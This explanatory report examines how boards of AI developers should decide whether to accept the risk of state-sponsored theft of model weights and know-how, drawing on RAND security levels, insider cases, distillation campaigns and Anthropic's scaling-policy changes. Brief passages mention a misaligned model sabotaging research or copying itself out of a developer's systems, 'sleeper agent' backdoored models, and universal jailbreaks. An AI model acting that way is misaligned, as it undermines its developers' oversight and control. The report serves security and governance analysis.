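# How AI Developers' Boards Should Decide Which State-Level Threats to Accept

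## What does it mean for a board to accept a state-level threat?

A company that develops advanced AI models accepts a state-level threat when it trains, keeps or deploys a model even though a foreign intelligence service could probably steal it. In the simplest case, the head of security tells the board of directors that the company's protections should stop criminals but would not stop a determined state. The board can then hold the model back until the protections improve, or go ahead and accept the risk.

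OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be in this position now. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) relayed a Financial Times report from December 2026 that placed both companies at or just below the level of protection that stops criminal groups. Unlike a criminal group, a state-level attacker is an intelligence service, a military or a group working for one, and it has a state's money, staff and legal powers.

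### Why a stolen model stays stolen

The main target of such a theft is the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever copies them can run and alter the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why weights deserve more protection than the other parts of an AI system. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing and data, and reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who gets the weights avoids that cost. Running a finished model is far cheaper, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) by RAND's estimate. At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

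Nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights. The thief takes a copy, so the developer may not notice the loss, and it cannot recall a file that the thief can duplicate at will. The developer also cannot monitor how the stolen model is used, refuse requests or close accounts, because those controls work only on its own servers. Many other safeguards are built into the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove them and spread the unrestricted model widely. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its day, citing Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024.

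A board therefore cannot correct a bad decision afterwards, the way a company can reset leaked passwords. It faces the same decision even if it keeps a model off the market, because weights exist from the start of training. RAND's list of settings that need protection covers training runs, research and internal use as well as products sold to customers.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each class to a security level, SL1 to SL5. It based the scale on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and in government, and on a catalogue of 38 ways to steal model weights. Each attacker class has all the abilities of the classes below it, and each security level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

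| Attacker class | Example | Matching level | Some of the protections it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | A hobbyist, or a hacker who sprays the same attack at thousands of targets | SL1 | Login with more than a password; logs of who opened what |
| OC2 | A professional hacker working alone, or a skilled group making a moderate effort | SL2 | Weights only on servers, in guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
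| OC3 | A famous criminal hacking group, industrial spies, a disgruntled employee | SL3 | Access only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| OC4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence agency, one of a hundred or more in a year | SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; integrity tests for staff; four independent layers |
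| OC5 | One of the handful of operations that the most capable states put first | SL5 | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

The classes grade operations, so one intelligence agency can appear in two of them. Its everyday work falls in OC4, while its operations against the few targets its government cares about most fall in OC5. Which class a board faces therefore depends on how badly a particular state wants a particular model, and that can change when the model improves. Moving from SL3 to SL4 also requires new kinds of defence as well as better versions of the existing ones. Eight of RAND's 38 methods of theft are probably out of reach for everyone up to OC3 but probably feasible for states, so a company can defend itself very well against criminals and still have no defence against those eight.

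*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the top of the scale as an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, with skills years ahead of anything public and access that their state has built up over decades. The document is a first draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the leading developers. It calls for a network with no outside connection, and within it separate enclaves for the weights, with a physical cap on how much data can leave. It mainly addresses the case of a developer close to automating AI research. Much of a model's value then comes from work inside the company, so the most tempting target may be a model that no customer uses.

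RAND words its levels cautiously, and a board should read them that way. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the matching attackers, or most of them. For SL5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim this. It added in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels connect protections to likely results, but RAND says explicitly that they do not determine how much security a given model needs, so someone still has to decide which results are good enough.

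### Where insiders fall

An insider is a person with authorised access who steals, alters or leaks data. RAND does not count insiders among the threats SL2 addresses, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. It adds them at SL3, alongside criminal syndicates, because the two cost about the same to defend against.

A board relying on SL3 should understand that it covers insiders who act alone, like the disgruntled employee in RAND's example, but not those who steal for a government, willingly or under pressure. RAND's catalogue lists bribery, extortion and sending a candidate to apply for a job as ways a government can get such an insider. RAND grades the whole operation rather than the individual, so an engineer who works for a foreign service belongs in OC4 or OC5 with that service. That engineer may have the same access as the disgruntled employee, but also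 has a state's money, tools and patience behind them.

Companies have limited means against this second danger. RAND's SL4 adds integrity testing for employees and vetting for investors and others with influence, and SL5 adds personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material. Thiergart and colleagues propose five sensitivity levels for staff. People near the bottom get baseline checks, while those at the top are interviewed along with their referees, monitored intensively, and placed under restrictions that continue after they leave. Sensitive operations need two people. The task force calls this the closest a private company can get to a government security clearance, but lists whether it is strong enough as an open question. Some developers may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers before they can vet people well enough.

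RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worth the drawbacks. Better software for handling weights would ease the conflict, since researchers could then work with a model without being able to copy it.

Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider, because it might sabotage research or copy itself outside the developer's systems. They expect defences against such a model to overlap heavily with those against states, though their first draft has no measures specific to misaligned models.

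### Appetite, tolerance and what remains

Risk managers in every industry distinguish risk appetite from risk tolerance. *Risk appetite* is the amount and kind of risk a board is willing to take in pursuit of the company's aims. A developer's board might be willing to expose an ordinary office assistant to foreign spies, but not a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Risk tolerance* is the measurable limit that puts the appetite into practice for one risk. Here, the limit might be that no model above the company's threshold for biological danger may be kept on systems rated below SL4, even for a day. Without such a limit, nobody can say when the company has exceeded its appetite.

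*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after protections are in place. For a developer at SL3, it includes nearly all the risk from attacks in OC4 and OC5, and some from criminals and lone insiders, because SL3 makes their failure likely but not certain. Even a perfect SL5 would leave some risk.

There are four things a company can do about a risk, and they are not equally useful against the theft of weights:

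- It can reduce the risk, by moving up the security scale. This is the obvious course, and it is slow and expensive at the top.
- It can transfer the risk, usually through insurance or a contract. A policy may pay for the company's losses, but it does not make the weights secret again, and strangers whom the stolen model harms are not parties to it.
- It can avoid the risk by not training the model, or by deleting the weights before anyone takes them.
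- It can accept the risk, which means deciding to carry what remains instead of reducing, transferring or avoiding it.

Publishing a model's weights fits awkwardly into this scheme. As RAND notes, there is no point in guarding particular copies once the public has them. The risk of theft disappears because every state and criminal can now have the model for free. A board that publishes therefore accepts all the consequences of theft, and should first ask whether the model is dangerous enough to keep under control.

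In practice, developers combine these responses. A developer may build towards SL4 while running its current models at SL3, which reduces the risk for later models and accepts it for current ones. The acceptance then covers specific models over a specific period, so a board can examine it more easily than a vague statement such as "We take security very seriously".

### Acceptance by silence

A board explicitly accepts a state-level threat when it records a dated decision that identifies the model, the attacker the company cannot stop, the evidence the directors saw and the person who answers for the risk. A board accepts the threat by silence when the company carries the same risk but nobody has decided to. For example, the board approves a training budget, the training run produces a model, and the company protects it with measures meant for criminals, but the directors never discuss foreign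 intelligence services. Recording the decision does not make the model harder to steal, but it gives the directors a chance to refuse the risk and a record to revisit when the facts change. Directors who sign a record they do not understand have done little better than directors who were never asked.

The easiest way for a board to accept a state-level threat without noticing is to delay preparing for it. Thiergart and colleagues devoted their first draft to measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware. They point out that a developer has to approach chip makers while a new chip is still being designed, because it cannot influence the design later. They want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of choosing to. A board that puts off the spending in 2026 because no current model needs such protection is accepting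 the risk that in 2028 it will have a model that does, and no way to protect it.

### What boards decide and what managers decide

As Anthropic summarises the usual arrangement, a board chooses and oversees a company's leaders, above all the chief executive, and those leaders hire and manage everyone else. Applied to the theft of model weights, this makes management responsible for working out who might attack, testing the defences, choosing the controls and reporting honestly which security level the company has reached. The board sets the risk appetite, approves the limits and decides whether the company may carry a risk that exceeds them.

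Several of RAND's measures at the higher security levels are not technical. The SL4 measures include putting leak prevention ahead of a company's other goals and giving its security team the power to resist other departments. The SL5 measures include strongly preferring security over keeping a service running. A security chief cannot reorder the company's goals alone, and a chief executive who depends on the service for revenue has reasons not to. The board should therefore make these decisions, even though they appear in a list of security controls.

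Management also shapes the question before directors see it. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group determines the threats and judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. If directors hear only that the safeguards are sufficient, they have no decision to make about which threats to accept.

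### Who would decide at each developer

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for the business it controls. The business is a public benefit corporation, a company that undertakes to serve a public purpose as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee would most naturally decide whether to accept a state-level threat. The committee began as an advisory body. In September 2024, the chief executive left the committee and it gained the power to delay new models, Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*.

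The committee's present powers come from the October 2025 restructuring and the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). It has, in effect, a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can demand protective measures, and it can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. If protecting the weights counts as a security issue, as the word suggests, the directors cannot defend accepting a threat by pointing to the revenue they would have lost by delaying, and would have to argue that going ahead served humanity better than waiting.

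It is harder to say how well the committee could use these powers against theft. The memorandum expressly mentions halting releases, but weights can be stolen as soon as training begins. Although the committee's remit does cover model development, Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security". The group also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, has its own staff. Still, the committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others.

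The committee's independence depends on a few people, because most directors sit on both boards. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's. Delaware's attorney general required at least two directors who sit only on that board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so he appears to be the second director required.

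Anthropic has a single board, and its safeguard is how the directors are chosen. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its October filing to go public, a Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman 2023), written by outside lawyers who advised the company, describes a body of experts whose power to choose directors would grow over time. The Trust recently chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, whom Anthropic introduced as a veteran of a heavily regulated industry. Anthropic describes the Trust's other role as advising the board and the leadership. So the board would decide whether to accept a state-level threat. If the Trust disliked the decision, its main response would be to change the directors, perhaps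 after the model was already in use.

The founders also keep a good deal of power. Their single special share carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, and two of them sit on the board and serve as chief executive and president. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

Anthropic's directors also follow a different rule from OpenAI's. The law requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They may therefore weigh the cost of a delay, so long as they also weigh the harm a stolen model could do to people. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think the structure leaves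 the company wide leeway in measuring that benefit. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Moving from SL3 to SL4 would be such a test, since RAND expects it to reduce a company's productivity and convenience as well as cost money.

At Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the parent company's board would make the decision, and it oversees advertising, software or cloud computing as well as AI. The directors must divide their time between model theft and every other risk the group faces, and often handle such risks in an audit committee whose first duty is the accounts. A group of this size can spend more on security than a young AI company, and may have decades of experience with foreign hackers. But none of the three is a public benefit corporation, and no rule requires their directors to give public safety a fixed place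 in the decision. Google included "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 IPO prospectus, but ABC News notes that the words were never legally binding.

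## How exposed are AI developers to state theft and insiders?

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Its main evidence was a set of security reviews. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the paper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Reuters said it could not independently verify the report.

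The board of a company at SL3 is accepting the threat from states, and the board of a company "just below" it is also accepting part of the threat from criminals. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the paper that neither is fully at SL3.

According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen wants the companies to protect themselves better by cutting their systems off from outside networks, controlling their suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies' spending on security doesn't match how they talk about risk, and that the government should require them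 to do more.

### How far to trust the reviews

Anthropic disputes the Financial Times' description of the reviews, saying that RAND carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic's reply is the main public evidence that RAND did the reviews, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND only with writing the standard used. EconoTimes adds that the rating applies to the companies, not to particular models. A company-wide rating would not show whether a developer guards its strongest unreleased model better than the rest.

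Reviewers without access can study what a company publishes, talk to people who have worked there and look at past incidents, but they cannot check whether a control works. They may miss good defences that the company keeps quiet about, but they may equally miss weaknesses that only an inspection would reveal. Anthropic's objection is therefore a reason to treat the rating as imprecise, but not much reason to think it too harsh. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also puts state attackers with novel methods outside what its safeguards cover.

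The critics are not entirely independent of the scale either. RAND thanked Neuberger among the experts who contributed to its 2024 report. It also thanked Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so at least one member of that committee already understands the levels.

Other outsiders had already reached similar conclusions. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 study of American data centres whose authors had circulated an unredacted version inside the White House. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the reviewers all work from the same public facts.

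A successful break-in in 2026 is better evidence of how exposed developers are. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They took control of two employee accounts in July, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026), and reached OpenAI's private code, according to *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, 2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) notes that the intrusion was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws.

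Access to source code does not imply access to weights, which a company can hold on separate and better guarded systems. Still, three researchers are much closer to RAND's OC2, a skilled group making a moderate effort, than to an intelligence agency. Because they got in, a board can be fairly sure that a state could get at least as far. A failure would have been less informative, since a state with a thousand times their resources might still have succeeded.

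Attackers' use of Claude also matters. RAND published its scale in 2024, when AI models gave attackers much less help. If a small team with a good model can now do what once took a larger team, the same defences stop fewer attackers, and a company can drop down the scale without changing anything.

### The insider record

The best documented insider case at a leading developer is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, some 19 months after he began copying and less than two weeks before he resigned.

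Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reported that prosecutors identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets. These covered how Google designs its specialised chips and organises them into the supercomputers that train large models. Ding did not take model weights, which would have given a thief one finished model, but these documents could help someone build the machinery for training many. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

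In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of such proof but let the trade-secret counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

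Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October, the US government imposed sanctions on his company and on four entities connected with a Chinese start-up investor.

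Based on the judge's findings, Ding was an ordinary insider acting for his own gain, the kind that SL3 should stop. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet it went on for almost a year at a company with far more security staff than most AI developers. An insider trained by an intelligence service would presumably have made fewer mistakes. Google may well have tightened its controls since 2023, so the case is better evidence of how such thefts happen than of how likely one is today.

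Prosecutors said that Ding began stealing three years after he was hired in 2019, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him. Even a perfect background check at hiring would therefore have found nothing, and only monitoring during his employment could have caught him.

It can also be hard to distinguish a private thief from a state's agent. At the end of 2023, Ding applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government and wrote that he planned to help China build internationally competitive computing power. A government with such a programme can benefit from a theft that no official ordered, and a court may correctly find no espionage even though the technology ends up where the state wants it.

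Employees also take secrets to domestic rivals. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. These are one side's allegations, and they provide little evidence about foreign intelligence services. But an employee who can take a file to a competitor could also sell it to a government.

Contractors add to the number of people with access. In April 2026, contractors misused their access to an Anthropic model. Using a model without permission does much less damage than copying its weights, because the developer can cut the user off. But an insider programme that covers only employees would miss contractors, and a board that asks how many staff can reach a model should also ask how many people at its suppliers can.

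### Has a state ever stolen a closed model?

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading developer's closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. The leaks that RAND counts, from Meta and Mistral, are not known to have been state operations.

The lack of public reports of theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A developer may not notice that someone has copied its weights. If it does notice, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a government that learns of the theft through its own spying may classify what it knows. States have stayed hidden in well-defended networks before. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who was lead author of RAND's 2024 report, describes a Russian operation that planted hidden access in 18,000 organisations, then used it against more than 200 chosen targets, including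 a cybersecurity firm.

A stolen model might never show up in public, because a spy agency could run it privately on its own computers for hacking or analysis. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says it is quite possible that China has very good models it has not made public. If so, nobody can judge what the Chinese state has by testing Chinese companies' products.

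Some evidence points the other way. Chinese AI companies have gone to great trouble to copy American models by sending them millions of queries, often through intermediaries that hide who is sending them. A company that had the weights could query a stolen copy as much as it liked, without paying or hiding. The effort suggests that those companies, at least, did not have the weights of the models they were querying. It is little evidence about intelligence services, which may not share what they steal.

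A board should therefore not treat a clean record as a measure of the developer's exposure. A security team's report that it has found no sign of theft is useful only if the team can also explain which kinds of theft it would have found.

### What a thief would gain now

A thief who steals a model that is already on sale gets something many people can already use. The thief still gains considerably. *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, stresses that the thief escapes the developer's supervision. An unreleased model is worth more to a thief because it has abilities that nobody outside the company has and that defenders have not had time to prepare for.

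The extreme case is the theft of an AI system that does AI research better than people can. Harjas argues that American developers justify their haste by the need to stay ahead of China, and that this theft would erase their lead just when they need it in order to slow down and work on safety. On this view, a developer that cannot stop a state from stealing such a system should not build it.

The strength of the argument depends on the size of the lead and the thief's computing power. In June 2026, Axios reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely closed the gap in quality. Others answered that good test scores do not mean China has solved its shortage of computing power. An automated researcher is most useful in thousands of copies, and a country short of chips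 could not run as many as the developer it stole from. A chip shortage therefore limits the damage to the lead, but it does much less to limit the harm from a model that can plan cyberattacks or help with weapons, since a few copies might be enough.

An intruder might also change the weights without stealing them. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that appear harmless in tests and misbehave later. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that China could use similar techniques against AI systems meant for American infrastructure or defence. A board that considers only theft will overlook this risk, and the developer might go on selling the altered model.

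Since late 2026, leading AI companies have also held undisclosed discoveries that could be stolen. According to Faisal, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that these discoveries posed a "significant threat" to the cryptographic systems that protect bank transfers, private messages and state secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI joined six other technology companies in urging organisations to move as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

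Mehta describes the discoveries as software that can break certain encryption standards, while ynet describes them as mathematical findings that could weaken some existing methods and adds that American officials see no immediate or widespread threat. Even if the milder description is right, a foreign intelligence service has a strong reason to want the discoveries. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A stolen method could let them read years of stored messages at once, and moving to better encryption now would not protect what they have already collected.

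The findings complicate a board's decision in two ways. They may be small enough to fit in a document or one researcher's memory, so measures that stop huge files from leaving a data centre would not contain them. And if they leaked, the worst harm would fall on banks, governments and ordinary users of encryption, many of whom have no dealings with the developer. If an AI model made the discoveries, someone who stole the model might be able to reproduce them.

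### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy much of what a model can do without obtaining its weights. In distillation, one company sends a very large number of questions to another company's model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Developers routinely distill their own models, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version. Distillation becomes a form of theft when a company does it to another company's model and that company's terms forbid it.

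In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of distilling American models through accounts that hid their identity, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Five months later, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

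Based on RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs, a developer spends less than $5,000 to generate a billion tokens. Customers pay more, but even many times that amount is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. The agencies say that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

The advisory also accuses Moonshot AI of using a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The agencies had access to intelligence and to the companies' complaints, so their main accusation deserves weight. But some details are inconsistent. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not release those models until later that year.

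The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered or ran the campaigns. The distinction matters less to a board than it would in court, because companies that a government tolerates can keep trying for years, and the developer cannot expect that government to punish them.

Unlike the theft of weights, distillation yields an imitation, usually a weaker one, and works only on a model that the rival can query. A board can therefore block distillation by outsiders by keeping a model inside the company, though this would not prevent a break-in. The developer may also be able to limit the loss while it is happening by detecting and closing suspicious accounts. The agencies recommend that developers look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find with one another and subtly alter the answers they give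 to suspected copiers. The last measure could harm honest customers who fall under suspicion, since they would get worse answers without knowing why.

Some of the material comes from sources the developer doesn't control. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) points to the purchase of other people's conversations with American models, which is harder to stop than direct questioning. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. Raising a developer's security level would not stop a customer from selling its own records.

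Distilled models can also spread further than stolen weights would. An intelligence service has reason to keep a stolen model secret, but Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models. The committee found such models already in wide use across the American economy. If a dangerous ability survives distillation, it may end up in a model that anyone can download, with whatever safeguards the rival chose to add.

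A developer that sells access to a model has to accept some distillation. Its board can still decide which abilities to sell, to whom, and how much suspicious use to tolerate before restricting a product.

### Stealing know-how

Someone who learns how a developer builds its models can go on building new ones, whereas someone who steals weights gets only one model, which will soon be out of date. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to this kind of knowledge. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems.

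The value of such insights is partly measurable. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who acquired two years' worth of another developer's methods could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power. For a country short of chips, those methods could be more useful than a copy of any single model.

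Know-how is also much harder to secure. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the heads of its researchers. Some insights fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain them, in nine categories that extend well beyond hacking. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence operations and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. For weights, by contrast, RAND thought some routes were probably open only to states.

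Employees can cause many of these losses without being disloyal. A researcher may give away a method in a conference talk or over dinner with a friend at another company. Ordinary insider programmes are designed to detect disloyalty and unusual downloads, so they can miss these disclosures.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have a complete picture. They set out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same attacker classes as the levels for weights. The lowest two are mostly good ordinary practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information and an insider-threat programme, and the researchers think companies can probably reach it without becoming unrecognisable. ISL4 and ISL5, which are meant to stop capable states, could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and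 limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government help and years of preparation.

These restrictions hurt research more than protecting weights does, because scientists can do a good deal of work without being able to copy a model, but not easily without discussing ideas. A developer that limits what its researchers can discuss too strictly may lose some of the progress it is trying to protect. RAND's team leaves each company to weigh that risk.

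A company can reasonably choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that aims for SL4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its insights, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The reverse would not work, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A board that adopts the first combination accepts that a state will probably learn how its models work, and its directors should know that before they approve a budget for protecting the weights alone.

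## What have AI developers already chosen to accept?

Anthropic has published the fullest record of any AI developer of which attackers it does not expect to stop. Since September 2023 it has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, and it keeps old versions online with notes on what changed. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 2 December.

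The company first excluded targeted state attacks from its security standard, then excluded theft by the employees best placed to take its weights. In 2026 it withdrew its promise to have protection against states in place before its models reached the most dangerous abilities.

### What the 2025 standard covered

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) grouped the company's safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which are separate from RAND's security levels. ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers, and ASL-3 security should leave the company "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. ASL-4 would protect against states, but Anthropic had not yet worked out what that level would contain. The company expected ASL-3 security alone to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees.

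A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model also needed ASL-3 security if it could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. A model that could dramatically speed up AI development needed at least ASL-4 security, and Anthropic expected to require the same for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build CBRN weapons. So Anthropic did promise protection against states, but only once models had become much more capable.

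ASL-3 covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, along with criminals, terrorists, activists and corporate spies. It left out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, whether with a new kind of attack or by compromising an employee, and about ten non-state groups with similar resources.

Anthropic reasoned that these attackers would gain little. Further testing was meant to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reasoning is sensible for biological weapons, since a state with its own experts gets little from a model that helps beginners, but it is less convincing for hacking. The 2025 policy had no threshold for cyber operations, only a promise to keep assessing them, so a model could become very useful to a foreign military's hackers without requiring a higher standard.

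Anthropic had also accepted some risk of distillation by then. In October 2024 it dropped a commitment to protect models under ASL-2 against distillation, on the grounds that those models had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. A rival that copied such a model could still gain commercially.

### The footnote of May 2025

Version 2.1 of the policy, in force from 31 March 2025, listed employees among the people ASL-3 should stop. In a footnote, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, in version 2.2, Anthropic replaced the footnote with a promise to mitigate only "basic insider risk", and excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

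Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. All other insiders are "basic". An engineer with no training in espionage and no foreign contacts therefore counts as sophisticated if the job includes working with those systems. ASL-3 required less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop employees who act alone.

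The amendment changed the treatment of spies less than it appears to. The main text of version 2.1 already excluded state programmes that work by compromising insiders. The old footnote conflicted with that text, and the new one removed the conflict. The larger change concerned employees with access who steal for themselves, out of greed or anger.

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For the weapons threshold, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought employees capable of theft did not significantly change the risk, because there might be relatively few of them. For the automated research threshold, it worried about an AI system sabotaging work inside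 the company, which does not require theft.

The second reason is sound within its scope. The first is incomplete, because having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely but does not limit the harm from one. A single employee who put the weights on the internet would give everyone a model whose safeguards they could remove, and Anthropic could not fix that the way it can fix a jailbreak.

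Eight days after the amendment, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model deployed under ASL-3. If the company had failed to meet the standard, its policy would have required equally protective interim measures or, if those were not possible, deletion of the weights. Anthropic did not say in the changelog whether it could have met the old wording.

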